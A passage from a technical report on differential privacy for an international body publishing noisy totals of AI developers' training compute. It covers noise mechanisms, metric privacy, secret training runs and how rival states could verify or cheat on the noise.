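| Fat-tailed noise | 9.4 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
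| Square root, then Gaussian noise | 320 | 160 | 40 | 8 |

Compared with Gaussian noise, fat-tailed noise lowers the privacy loss of the two largest developers but raises it for the other eight. Laplace noise gives the largest developer most of the same reduction, with a much smaller increase for the rest. Finley and colleagues acknowledge this kind of trade-off. In one of their examples, with a standard deviation of 1,000, Laplace noise gives the lowest privacy loss for every record below about 5,500.

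The square root does badly here because the guarantee has to hold even if a developer is the only one in the data. Going from 0 to 40 changes the square root by 6.3, whereas going from 60 to 100 changes it by only 2.3. The method is better suited to tables where many totals cover one contributor or none.

None of these methods hides the largest developer. Whenever the published total was above 80, an observer could conclude that the developer was in the data. That rule would be wrong about once in 30,000 publications with Gaussian noise, once in 570 with Laplace noise and once in 200 with fat-tailed noise.

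### What the slower methods achieved

Finley and colleagues also used cattle and business data. The median cattle record had 10,200 animals and the largest had 1,341,000. They set the Gaussian noise so that the median record had a privacy loss of 1, which gives the largest record a loss of about 17,000. By their formulas, fat-tailed noise with the same standard deviation reduces the largest record's loss to 45 but raises the median record's loss to 3.8. A second fat-tailed distribution, whose loss grows even more slowly with record size, gives a loss of about 22 for the largest record and 9.5 for the median. They concluded that it was substantially worse for the vast majority of cattle records. A loss of 22 is also too high to give the largest record any practical protection.

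The new methods had a clearer advantage on the business data. Half of the 323,402 simulated establishments had two employees or fewer, while the largest had 19,589. If the noise is set for an establishment with two employees, one with nine has a privacy loss of 20 under Gaussian noise, compared with 8 under fat-tailed noise. About a quarter of the establishments had at least nine employees, so the lower loss benefited many of them.

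The fat-tailed methods were about as accurate as Gaussian noise, and nearly all their errors on state cattle totals were below 10%. The transformations were less accurate for large totals because their noise grows with the total. With the logarithm, more than three-quarters of the business totals had errors above 10%. The researchers based the noise settings on the confidential medians, which a real publisher could not do without using some of its privacy budget.

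*Debiasing Functions of Private Statistics in Postprocessing* (Calmon, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the transformation method to Laplace noise, which gives a stronger form of the guarantee, and shows how to remove the bias. If the publisher adds Laplace noise of scale b to a square root and squares the result, the answer is too high by 2b² on average, so the publisher subtracts 2b². Removing the bias matters when readers combine many small tables. If 100 totals are each too high by 1, their sum is too high by 100, but independent, unbiased errors of typical size 1 would add up to only about 10.

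Calmon and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the Census Bureau was considering per-record privacy for *County Business Patterns*. The Commerce Department's ban on noise has since ruled that out.

### Do large contributors need less protection?

Finley and colleagues, several of whom work at the Census Bureau, argue that another disclosure would do large firms less harm, because these firms often have to make public statements about figures that a statistical agency treats as confidential. Seeman and colleagues add that people may expect less privacy for a large organisation than for a small one, but note that federal law often protects firms however large their contributions are.

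Webb and colleagues object that officials would find it hard to justify giving some businesses strictly weaker guarantees than others. They accept that the presence of a large business is usually public knowledge, and propose protecting a range around its figures instead. By contrast, *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) proposes stronger protection for unusual records, because attacks on them succeed more often. In a compute total, protecting the largest developer more strongly by reducing its influence would have the same drawback as a low cap.

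The largest developer would be just as exposed if the body added the same noise and promised everyone a rho of 32, which weakens the objection about fairness. Under the unequal policy, the smaller developers at least learn that they are safer. But the body would also have to state openly that the largest developer has almost no protection, and defend this to that developer and its government.

The claim that large contributors are already public is also less convincing for AI than for ordinary business, because training compute is hard to estimate from outside and a state project might be secret. If the developer with 40 units were such a project and outsiders expected a total of about 60, they could infer from a published total near 100 that the project existed and roughly how large it was. The same noise would give a secret project of 4 units reasonable protection, so the method is least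 useful to states with the largest secret projects.

### If the largest developer refuses

American employers must by law file the records behind the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, so a large company cannot opt out because it dislikes the privacy policy. An international body would depend on states to join and to make their developers report, so the largest developer, or its government, could demand equal protection as a condition of taking part.

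Letting contributors choose their own level of protection, as some versions of personalised privacy do, would not solve the problem for a total, because the same noise has to protect every contributor. If the largest developer insisted on a rho of 0.5, the standard deviation would rise from 5 to 40, and the 95% range would widen from ±10 to ±78.

If the body refused the demand and the developer stayed out, the total would cover only 60 of the 100 units. If the developer instead took part in the first year and withdrew in the second, while the others' figures stayed the same, the published total would probably fall by 26 to 54 units. Anyone who knew about the withdrawal could use that drop to estimate the developer's compute.

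## Can a published total hide the exact figure instead of the developer's presence?

Ordinary differential privacy and the per-record version both limit membership inference, which means learning whether a contributor is in the data. For well-known AI companies, though, the secret is the size of their figure, and working that out is called attribute inference. If a monitoring body chose to prevent only attribute inference that is too precise, it would need much less noise, because it would have to hide the difference between 40 units of compute and, say, 45, rather than between 40 and 0.

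### Hiding a fixed amount

*Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, 2013) set out the general theory, now known as metric differential privacy. It replaces epsilon in the standard inequality with the distance between two datasets, using a measure the publisher chooses. Any published result must be almost equally likely to come from either of two close datasets, but observers may easily be able to distinguish datasets that are far apart.

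One of the paper's examples is a social network that wants to publish the earliest date on which any member of some group registered. Registration dates can differ by up to about 5,000 days, so at epsilon 0.1 ordinary Laplace noise would have a scale of 50,000 days. If the network only needs to hide shifts of up to five days in one person's date, the scale falls to 50 days, but an observer could still learn roughly when the person registered.

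*Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) applies the same idea to locations, making nearby ones hard to tell apart while letting distant ones be distinguished more easily. *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (2015) stresses that this protects a user's location, not the user's identity. A well-known AI developer would need similar protection, for its exact figure rather than its presence in the total.

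The body might decide to hide any change of up to 5 units in the figure of any one of the ten developers. At epsilon 1, the Laplace noise has scale 5, and the total of 100 has a 95% range of 85 to 115. The body needs no cap, because a change of 5 shifts the total by 5 however large the developer is. The drawback is that large developers get less protection relative to their size. The smallest developer's figure of 1 is hidden within a range of 0 to 6, while the largest developer's figure of 40 is hidden only within a range of 35 to 45.

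### The parallel with banks

Bank regulators also want totals from a few large, secretive firms. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed that banks calculate such totals together without showing their figures to anyone, including the regulator.

Suppose three banks hold 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each sends a random number between 0 and 3 to each of the others. Each bank then adds the numbers it received to its own figure, subtracts the numbers it sent, and adds or subtracts 3 until the result lies between 0 and 3. In the paper's example, the banks announce 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. These look random, but they add up to 3.6, and subtracting 3 gives the correct total of 0.6. The random numbers cancel because each is added once and subtracted once.

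The paper demonstrates the method on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The random numbers cancel completely, so the total has no error and the method has no privacy parameter. Abbe and colleagues prove that the banks learn nothing beyond the total. This is weaker than their claim that nobody can reverse-engineer such measures to learn about individual banks, because any two of the three banks could subtract their own figures from the total to get the third's.

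DStress, a system that Antonis Papadimitriou and colleagues described in 2017, addresses this gap by adding noise that hides shifts of a fixed sum of money, like the 5 units above. In a hypothetical example, hiding shifts of $1 billion in a simple total at epsilon 1 would take Laplace noise with a scale of $1 billion. A bank with $400 billion of loans would then have an epsilon of 400 for its presence, which is no protection, but the bank's existence is already public.

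Abbe and colleagues expected banks to adopt their method voluntarily and quickly. They pointed to Markit, a consortium that credit-derivatives dealers formed in 2001 to pool confidential prices. No regulator appears to have adopted either proposal.

### Hiding a percentage

Samuel Haney and colleagues developed a version for employers in 2017, using Census Bureau data that link firms to their workers. They found that standard differentially private methods added too much noise, so they started from what the confidentiality laws required and defined a guarantee that hides changes of up to a set percentage in an employer's size. With reasonable settings and an epsilon of 1 or more, their methods' errors were similar to those of the Bureau's existing methods and sometimes smaller, though not for some of the more complex tables.

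Ordinary noise is hard to scale to a percentage change because 10% of an unlimited figure is also unlimited. One of their methods therefore adds the noise to the logarithm of the total. If one developer's figure rises by 10%, the total rises by at most 10% and its logarithm by at most 0.095. At epsilon 1, Laplace noise with a scale of 0.095 gives the ten-developer total a 95% range of about 75 to 133.

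Equal percentages, like EZS noise, protect small shops too little and huge employers too much. Webb and colleagues therefore looked for a width between a fixed amount and a fixed percentage.

### Gaussian establishment differential privacy

Webb and colleagues call their definition Gaussian establishment differential privacy. Its central part is a neighbour function, ψ, which rescales the confidential figures before comparing them. Two possible figures for the same business, x and y, count as close if

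|ψ(x) − ψ(y)| ≤ γ,

where the publisher chooses the distance γ. All the values close to x form its uncertainty interval. Neighbouring datasets contain the same businesses with the same public characteristics, and differ only in one business's confidential figures, which must be close.

The function ψ must be continuous and increasing. Its curve must also flatten as x grows, so that larger businesses get intervals at least as wide in absolute terms, and ψ(eˣ) must be straight or curve upwards, so that those intervals are no wider in percentage terms. The logarithm only just meets the last condition, since it gives every business an interval of the same percentage width.

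Without the second condition, the protection can perversely favor larger businesses. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a reader can be almost certain that a small business has five employees, but can only narrow a larger one's count to between 310 and 970.

Webb and colleagues recommend the square root. With a distance of 0.5, an employer with 3 workers has an interval of 1.5 to 5, while one with 36,000 has an interval of about 35,810 to 36,190. They argue mainly from what an outsider could learn without the published statistics. Suppose someone surveys 10% of the people in a region and asks where they work. The typical error for an employer with 36,000 workers would be at most about 600, or 1.7%. For one with 3 workers, it could be more than 5, which is more than its entire workforce. The survey's error grows with the square root of the employer's size, so the interval should too.

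The strength of the guarantee is a separate choice, set by μ. As with ordinary Gaussian noise, μ limits an observer's test, but the test now compares two nearby figures instead of presence and absence. An observer who accepts a false-alarm rate of α can detect the second figure with probability at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The paper prefers μ to epsilon because it allows less noise for the same protection whenever the publisher answers more than one query.

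### The ten developers' intervals

The table shows three kinds of width for four of the developers. The distance of 0.15 in the logarithm gives the largest developer about the same interval as the square root does.

| Developer's compute | Fixed width of 5 | Square root, distance 0.5 | Logarithm, distance 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 to 45 | 34 to 47 | 34 to 46 |
| 20 | 15 to 25 | 16 to 25 | 17 to 23 |
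| 5 | 0 to 10 | 3.0 to 7.5 | 4.3 to 5.8 |
| 1 | 0 to 6 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 0.86 to 1.16 |

For the developer with 40, the square root is 6.32. Subtracting and adding 0.5 gives 5.82 and 6.82, whose squares are 33.9 and 46.6.

These intervals mark the values that an observer must find hard to tell apart. They do not limit what the observer can conclude with certainty, and protection fades gradually outside them. On the square-root scale, 40 and 20 are almost four steps of 0.5 apart, so the guarantee between them is only μ = 4, and an observer could distinguish them up to 99% of the time. A rival could probably learn which developer was largest, but could not tell whether it had used 36 or 40 units.

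### The noise in the total

The first of the paper's two methods, the ψ-mechanism, works like the square-root method for per-record privacy. It applies the neighbour function to the total, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ/μ, which is 0.5 for the ten developers at μ = 1. After the body squares the result and corrects its bias, the published total has a standard deviation of about 10.

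The size of this error depends on the true total, so the body cannot announce it exactly. With the square root, readers can estimate the error's size well from the published figure, but with the logarithm their estimates never become reliable, even for very large totals.

The noise also depends on the whole total, including small contributors that do not need it. The second method, the probably-no-clipping or pnc-mechanism, ties the noise to the largest contributor instead. It has three steps:

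1. Apply the ψ-mechanism to every contributor's own figure, and add a margin to each noisy result so that all of them are very probably above the true figures.
2. Use the highest of these limits to cap the contributions, and calculate how far a figure at the cap could move within its uncertainty interval.
3. Add Gaussian noise in proportion to that movement and publish the total along with the exact size of the noise.

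If a limit is too low, the total loses some accuracy but the guarantee still holds. The researchers set the margin so that a limit would be too low in at most 1% of cases.

With only ten developers, finding a cap in this way adds more noise to the total than it removes. If the body splits the privacy loss evenly between finding the cap and publishing the total, the cap typically comes out at about 72 and the total has a standard deviation of about 12. A cap of 50, set from public information, would require less noise. A figure at that cap can fall by 6.8 within its interval, so noise with a standard deviation of 6.8 is enough at μ = 1.

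| Method at μ = 1 | Standard deviation | 95% range for a total of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the developer's presence, cap of 50 | 50 | 2 to 198 |
| ψ-mechanism with the square root | 10 | 81 to 120 |
| pnc-mechanism with the square root | 12 | 77 to 123 |
| Square-root intervals, public cap of 50 | 6.8 | 87 to 113 |

The series is usable when the noise has a standard deviation of 6.8. If every developer increased its compute by 20%, the next year's published total would be lower than the first year's only about 2% of the time. The cap also matters less than before, since raising it from 50 to 100 increases the standard deviation only to 9.75.

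Publishing five annual totals with a combined μ of 1 would make each one less accurate. The noise in each would have a standard deviation of about 15, still less than a third of that needed to hide a developer's presence in a single total.

The ψ-mechanism would also let the body publish a noisy figure for every developer, by name, at the same μ of 1, because each developer's figure affects only its own entry in the list. The largest developer's entry would usually fall between 28 and 53. The sum of the ten entries would have a standard deviation of about 10, no worse than publishing the noisy total alone. Most developers would probably object to seeing their names beside any figure, however noisy, even though the list would be no more revealing than the total by the guarantee's measure.

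### The choice of unit

Square-root intervals depend on the unit of measurement. If the body recorded the same compute in units of 10^25 FLOP, the largest developer's figure would be 400 instead of 40. The square root of 400 is 20, and a distance of 0.5 would give an interval of 380 to 420. The table converts the results back to units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Unit used in the calculation | Interval for 40 | Interval for 1 |
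|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 38 to 42 | 0.71 to 1.34 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 34 to 47 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 22.5 to 62.5 | 0 to 6.7 |

If compute were measured in single FLOP, a distance of 0.5 would protect nothing. The body can correct for a change of unit by changing the distance. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the distance would have to be 1.58 to give the original intervals. A distance of 0.5 is easier to interpret for employment, because people are counted in whole numbers. For wages, the researchers had to choose a separate distance of 50.

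Growth in compute has the same effect as a smaller unit. Kumar and Manning project that the world's AI computation will grow roughly fourfold each year. If every developer's compute grew fourfold each year, the largest developer's interval would shrink from about 16% either way to 8% after one year and 0.5% after five. To keep the percentage constant, the body would have to double the distance every year.

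The logarithm avoids both problems, because a percentage difference means the same thing in every unit and at every size. But with a distance of 0.15, the ψ-mechanism gives the total a standard deviation of about 15 instead of 10. Small developers also get only 15% uncertainty, and a rival may already have a closer estimate than that for a company that trains one modest model.

The argument from surveys also points towards the logarithm for AI developers. Nobody estimates training compute by surveying a sample of people. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, which is an error in proportion to the figure. If the interval should match what outsiders can learn in other ways, a fixed factor suits compute better than a square root.

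### Tests on employment records

Webb and colleagues tested both methods on confidential records from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages for one unnamed American state. They used the square root with a distance of 0.5 and a total μ of about 2.28. At that setting, an observer with a 5% false-alarm rate could tell two close values apart up to 74% of the time, so the protection was fairly weak.

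For each of three months, the system added noise to the number of jobs at every establishment, in the whole state, in each industry, in each county, and in each industry within each county. It then searched for a set of artificial establishment records that fitted the noisy counts as closely as possible, and tabulated those records. The table gives the difference between the resulting figures and the true ones, using the median difference where there are many groups.

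| Number of jobs in | ψ-mechanism | pnc-mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The state | −6,198 | −118 |
| Each broad industry | −293 | −48 |
| Each detailed industry | −9 | −1 |
| Each county | −252 | −11 |
| Each broad industry within a county | −18 | −4 |
| Each detailed industry within a county | −1 | −1 |

Nearly all the groups whose figures were off by more than 3% were small ones, where the method has to cause large percentage errors to protect anyone. Publishing figures with these errors is far better than withholding most of the figures, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does now.

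The errors are mostly negative, probably because of how the ψ-mechanism's accuracy has to be estimated. An answer that happens to be too low also appears more precise than it is, so the system gives it too much weight when building the artificial records. The pnc-mechanism largely avoids this because it publishes the true size of its noise. Its average county error of −4,331 jobs is hard to explain, though, because the counties should add up to the state total, which was off by only 118 jobs.

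The researchers also built artificial data for New Jersey, with 208,868 establishments, and Rhode Island, with 25,420. For comparison, they tested Gaussian noise that hid whether an establishment was in the data, and it made the statistics nearly useless. The pnc-mechanism was best for employment and for state totals. The ψ-mechanism was better for wages by industry, probably because a single establishment is more likely to dominate an industry's wages than its employment. The pnc-mechanism doesn't help the ten developers because they are much more like those industries than like a state with thousands of employers.

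### Who sets the width?

Webb and colleagues leave the neighbour function and distance to the publisher, and suggest basing them on how accurate public information appears to be. The way a company rounds its own figures can help. They infer from Disneyland's rounded headcount that it may be comfortable with an uncertainty of between 50 and 500 workers. Similarly, OpenAI's published figure of 1.9 gigawatts suggests that it accepts an uncertainty of about 3% for its total power. The body cannot make this inference when a developer publishes no figure, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its largest training runs.

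Most of the saving in noise comes from protecting a narrower interval. If outsiders know the largest developer's compute only to within a factor of 2.2, they can place it between about 18 and 88. The square-root guarantee covers only 34 to 47. With noise of 6.8, a rival that knew the other nine figures could subtract them from the published total and usually place the largest between 27 and 53. The rival would learn a great deal even though the guarantee held.

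To protect the whole factor of 2.2, the body would need a cap of 88 and noise with a standard deviation of 48. That is a little over half the noise it would need to hide the developer's presence with the same cap. Most of the improvement in the earlier table therefore comes from letting outsiders learn more than they know now.

The guarantee still has some value when outside estimates are already narrower than the interval. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that the closer together an observer's remaining candidates are, the less a published result can help the observer choose among them. If a rival already knew that the largest developer had used between 38 and 42 units, then with noise of 6.8 it could tell those two values apart at most 15% of the time. But the developer would be wrong to think that its figure was hidden between 34 and 47. Outsiders already know SpaceXAI's chip capacity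 to within about 14%, so an interval of 15% would slightly overstate their uncertainty.

A second publisher can also narrow the protected interval. If a member state released its own statistics with a square-root distance of 0.25, its interval for a figure of 40 would be 37 to 43. Webb and colleagues show how to combine guarantees with different widths. Here the joint guarantee would cover only the narrower interval, and if each publisher used μ = 1, the joint μ would be at most 1.41.

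Protection is also weaker for groups than for individual developers, as under the ordinary guarantee. A government that wants to hide its national total would therefore need a wider interval than a company that wants to hide only its own figure.

### Secret training runs

This approach assumes that presence is public. In the employment census, a business's existence, location and industry are all treated as public, so the publisher may release exact counts of businesses. If a monitoring body did the same and reported ten developers when outsiders knew of nine, it would expose a secret project, however much noise it added to the compute figures.

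The body could avoid this by keeping a record for a possible secret project in every member state and entering 0 where none exists. Revealing a project would then mean distinguishing its compute from 0, which is a form of attribute inference. But with the square root and a distance of 0.5, the interval around 0 reaches only 0.25 units. A project of 4 units is four steps away, so the general guarantee is μ = 4, and an observer could detect the project up to 99% of the time from the statistics that protect it least.

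Webb and colleagues show how to widen the protection for small figures by combining two neighbour functions, so that the new interval contains both of the old ones. The body could use this method to hide changes of up to 4 units in any figure while keeping the square-root intervals for the largest developers. The world total would need no extra noise, because noise with a standard deviation of 6.8 already hides a change of 4. An observer who knew every other developer's figure would detect the project at most 15% of the time.

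The same observer would still notice a secret project of 40 units nearly every time, because adding it would shift the total by almost six standard deviations. Hiding it at μ = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 40, so the 95% range for a total of 100 would again run from about 22 to 178.

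## Who would choose the noise and check it among rival states?

All of these methods depend on settings that someone must choose. A national statistical office answers to one government, but a monitoring body would answer to rival states. Its treaty would have to specify who chooses the settings and how the other members can check that the body uses them.

### What states would have to agree on

A treaty, or a committee it set up, would have to settle at least five questions. In answering them, states that host large developers would usually want to reveal less about compute than other states would.

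| Question | Answer that hides more | Answer that reveals more |
|---|---|---|
| What does the guarantee hide? | A developer's presence in the data | A narrow range around its figure, or one training run |
| How strong is the guarantee? | μ of 0.5 | μ of 2 |
| Which statistics get most of the privacy budget? | Counts of incidents | Totals of training compute |
| Which figures does the body publish exactly? | None | The number of developers |
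| Who sees the unprotected data? | A few inspectors | Officials from every member state |

Suppose one state hosts the developers with 40 and 20 units in the ten-developer example. It already knows 60 of the 100 units exactly. If it can estimate the other 40 to within 10%, it knows that the world total is between 96 and 104. A published total with a standard deviation of 6.8, the lowest in the earlier comparison of methods at μ = 1, has a 95% range of 87 to 113. This state therefore loses almost no information because of the noise, which also protects its developers. A state with no developers and a weak intelligence service may have no better source than the published total, so it loses the most information.

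States would find it easier to compromise by changing what the guarantee hides than by changing its strength. Suppose the states without developers insist on a 95% range of plus or minus 20 for the world total. If the guarantee has to hide a developer's presence with a cap of 50, μ must be 4.9, and an observer who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can detect the developer 99.9% of the time. With square-root intervals and the same cap, μ is only 0.67, and the observer could distinguish two figures at the edge of an interval at most 16% of the time.

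The members would also compete for a shared privacy budget. If the body divides a total μ of 1 evenly among three statistics, each has 1.73 times as much noise as a single statistic using the whole budget. Adding a fourth raises the noise in all of them by another 15%. Giving every state the table it asked for would therefore make all the tables less accurate.

If the members could not agree on the settings, the treaty's default rule would apply, and both obvious defaults favour states with large developers. If the body could publish nothing until everyone agreed, those states could block publication by withholding their agreement. The other default would keep last year's settings. As compute grew, a fixed cap would cut off more of the largest developers' figures, so the published total would show less and less of the growth.

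The body would lose little by starting with more noise, because it can publish a more accurate figure later but cannot take back one it has already published. With Gaussian noise, releasing a figure in two steps wastes none of the privacy budget. For example, the body could first publish a total at μ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 13.6. If the members later agreed on an overall μ of 1, it could publish the same total again with fresh noise at μ = 0.87. Readers who averaged the two figures, giving more weight to the second, would get a standard deviation of 6.8, the same as from a single release at μ = 1.

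### Noisy totals and treaty limits

A noisy total is poor evidence that states have kept to a limit. Suppose a treaty caps the world's training compute at 100 units, the true total is 95, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The published figure would exceed the cap 16% of the time. If the true total stayed at 95 for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 58%.

The members could agree to ignore small excesses. To keep the risk of a false accusation at 1% when the true total is exactly 100, they would have to act only on published figures above 111.6. They would then fail to act on a true total of 110 in 63% of cases. Even when they correctly detected an excess, the published figure would not show which state was responsible.

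Inspectors would therefore work from exact records. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence they could use: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and similar quantities, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Power readings could help inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the computation a data centre carried out. These sources have errors too, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until much more research is done. Inspectors can reduce such errors by gathering more evidence, whereas the body cannot reduce the noise in a public statistic without weakening the privacy guarantee.

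A public finding of compliance also reveals confidential data. If the body announces that no developer exceeded a limit of 45 units, everyone learns that the largest used at most 45. Because such findings are exact, the treaty would have to list them as exceptions to the privacy guarantee, much as the Census Bureau did with state populations.

Who can see the exact records matters as much as the noise. If American and Chinese officials both saw the records of every declared training run, the noise in the public statistics would not protect either country's developers from the other government.

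### How a publisher could cheat

Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, point out that a dishonest publisher can distort a statistic and blame the random noise. A publisher cannot prove its innocence by revealing the noise, because anyone could then subtract the noise to get the exact figure.

An official who wants the world total to look smaller could run the approved software ten times and publish the lowest result. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6.8 units, this lowers the published figure by about 10.5 units on average. A single honest run would give a figure at least that low about 6% of the time, so the result would look unusual but not suspicious.

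A smaller bias is harder to catch. If the official subtracted 5 units from every annual total, even an auditor who had the exact totals would need about eight years of figures before the average error was two standard deviations from zero. Other members, who would see only the published figures, might never find out.

An official can also cheat by weakening the protection. Anyone who learns the random draw can work out the exact total and pass it to a government. Sun and He (2025) warn in *VDDP* that an attacker could plant a backdoor in privacy software that greatly weakens the guarantee, and outsiders examining the output would see nothing wrong.

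### Publishing the method

The simplest remedy is to publish the software, the settings and the expected error of each statistic. This does not weaken differential privacy, and it lets outside experts look for mistakes. But it would not stop an official from running the software ten times and publishing only one result, because the members could not see how many results the official had discarded.

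Even published designs can contain mistakes. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, found the same flaw in six systems for generating noise jointly. These systems draw a standard random number and multiply it by the required scale. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the multiplication can never produce some values.

In a simplified case, the software generates noise by drawing a whole number and multiplying it by 3. If the body publishes 106, the true total could be 100, because the noise would be 6. It could not be 60, because the noise would be 46, which is not a multiple of 3. An observer deciding between those two totals could rule out 60 with certainty, however large the noise is.

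Fu and Wang tested this attack on two of the systems, Orchard and DP-BREM+. When the scale was at least 2, they could tell almost every time whether one person's record was in the data. They rebuilt the noise generators from the papers' descriptions because the released code did not include them.

### Sharing the noise among rivals

Members could generate the noise jointly, so no single office would need to control it. With ten members, each could draw a random number with a tenth of the required variance and add it to the total inside an encrypted computation. Together the draws would supply the full noise, and no member would know their sum. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) uses this method to answer many queries at once without a central office.

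However, members who collude can subtract their own draws to reduce the noise. If t of N members do so, a fraction 1 − t/N of the variance remains. With ten members and a standard deviation of 6.8, four colluders reduce the standard deviation to 5.3 and nine reduce it to 2.2.

The members can prevent this by adding more noise. If two rival blocs shared control, each could add enough noise to protect the data by itself, so neither would have to trust the other to add enough. The standard deviation of the published total would then rise from 6.8 to 9.6. With ten members that distrust one another, it would rise to 21.5.

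A member could still cheat by adding a number it had chosen instead of one drawn at random. Fu and Wang (2024) report in *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy* that this method is efficient but safe only if everyone follows the rules. They added a statistical test for suspicious draws. Such a test needs many draws, and a body that published a few figures a year would have very few.

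Sun and He describe a subtler attack, in which each participant's noise looks correct by itself but the draws are related. For example, if one bloc learned the other's draw and added the same number with the opposite sign, the noise would cancel and the body would publish the exact total.

The strongest version generates the noise inside the encrypted computation, so that no participant knows any part of it. Fu and Wang's new method does this safely even if all but one of the participants collude, provided that everyone follows the procedure. When they timed the flawed older approach between two parties on a slow network, it took about 19 seconds to generate one Laplace value and 61 seconds to generate one Gaussian value. Their method was up to 1,300 times faster for Laplace values and up to 550 times faster for Gaussian values. Speed matters when a system needs thousands of random numbers,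 but a body that published twenty statistics a year could wait a minute for each.

### Proving that the noise is honest

Biswas and Cormode designed a procedure that lets anyone check the noise without seeing it. It uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes in that the sender cannot change the number inside and nobody else can read it. Anyone can also combine several commitments into one that holds the sum of their numbers.

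For a count, such as the number of developers that had an incident, the procedure has five steps:

1. Each developer seals its answer, 0 or 1, and proves that the envelope holds one of these two numbers without showing which.
2. The publisher seals a long list of secret bits and proves in the same way that each is 0 or 1.
3. The publisher and the checkers toss a public coin for each bit. Each of them seals a random number before anyone reveals theirs, and the sum decides the toss, so the coin is fair if at least one of them is honest.
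4. Wherever the coin shows 1, the publisher changes the secret bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. It adds all the resulting bits to the true count, then publishes the sum with a key to the combined envelope.
5. The checkers make the same changes to the sealed bits, combine them with the developers' envelopes and use the key to confirm the published number.

A publisher that wanted a high figure might choose only 1s for its secret bits, but the public coins would turn about half of them into 0s, which keeps the noise fair. The noise stays secret because the publisher's bits are private. Readers subtract half the number of bits from the published figure, since that is the average amount the noise adds.

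In a test with a million contributors and 262,144 coins, the whole procedure took about 19 seconds on an Apple M1 computer, excluding time spent sending messages. That many coins give noise with a standard deviation of 256. Proofs about the secret bits took most of the 19 seconds, so the computing time depends mainly on the amount of noise.

Publishing a total of training compute would also require a proof that each developer's capped figure lies between zero and the cap. If the body measured compute to the nearest tenth of a unit, generating noise with a standard deviation of 6.8 units would take about 18,500 coin tosses. At the speed in the test, the tosses and the proofs about the bits would take about 1.3 seconds.

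Sun and He's method proves that each server drew its Laplace noise correctly. They report that it produces proofs between 50 and about 4,000,000 times faster than Biswas and Cormode's, with the largest gains at very small values of epsilon, though they estimated the older method's longest running times instead of measuring them. Their method covers only simple sums and counts, and they have not extended it to Gaussian noise, which works better for repeated publication. Biswas and Cormode's slower method might suit a monitoring body better because its noise is the sum of many coin tosses, which closely follows a Gaussian distribution.

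Biswas and Cormode show that no proof of this kind can be secure against both a publisher and a checker with unlimited computing power. A state would therefore have to trust that its rivals had not secretly learned to break the underlying cryptography.

A participant can also quit before the result is published. In the multi-server design, each server receives the result before the public does, and nothing is published if one of them stops. A state that ran a server could look at the year's total and then block its release. The other members would know which state had quit, but the treaty would need a penalty for quitting and a rule against redrawing the noise until that state liked the result.

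Companies already use parts of this technology. Apple combines differential privacy with Prio, a system that adds up encrypted contributions, to collect information about the places and objects in users' photos. Mozilla has also used Prio. Biswas and Cormode show that a single dishonest server in Prio can exclude an honest contributor without being caught. If rival states ran the servers, one state could secretly leave another state's developer out of the total.

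Developers could still report false figures even if the noise were added correctly. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) suggests how a person could give a noisy answer about their age and prove that it came from a digitally signed identity card, without showing the card. Similarly, inspectors could sign each developer's compute figure after checking it, and the monitoring body could prove that it had used only signed figures. This proof would not catch false figures that the inspectors had missed.

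### When contributors pool their figures

Developers or allied states could also collude by pooling their figures and subtracting them from a published total. Encrypting the calculation does not prevent this, because the nine smaller developers could still work out from an exact total what the largest used.

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about a record, even if the observer knows every other record. The nine can therefore improve their estimate by pooling figures, but not beyond the limit the body set in advance. Whether that limit holds depends on who knows the noise. The table uses a guarantee of μ = 1 with square-root intervals and a cap of 50.

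| How the body protects the total | Standard deviation of the published total | Where the nine can place the largest developer, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption only | 0 | Exactly 40 |
| A central office adds the noise | 6.8 | 27 to 53 |
| Each developer adds a tenth of the variance | 6.8 | 36 to 44 |
| Each developer adds the full noise | 21.5 | 27 to 53 |
| A joint computation generates noise that nobody knows | 6.8 | 27 to 53 |

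The central office and the joint computation give the same result, but everyone has to trust the office. If one of its officials told the nine what the noise was, they could work out the 40 exactly.

States that receive statistics can collude too. Suppose the body let each of twenty member states request its own copy of the world total, with fresh noise and a μ of 1 for each copy. The states could average their copies to reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 6.8 to 1.5, and the combined μ would be 4.5. The treaty would therefore have to set one privacy budget for all members together, and that budget would have to cover anything the body sent them in confidence.
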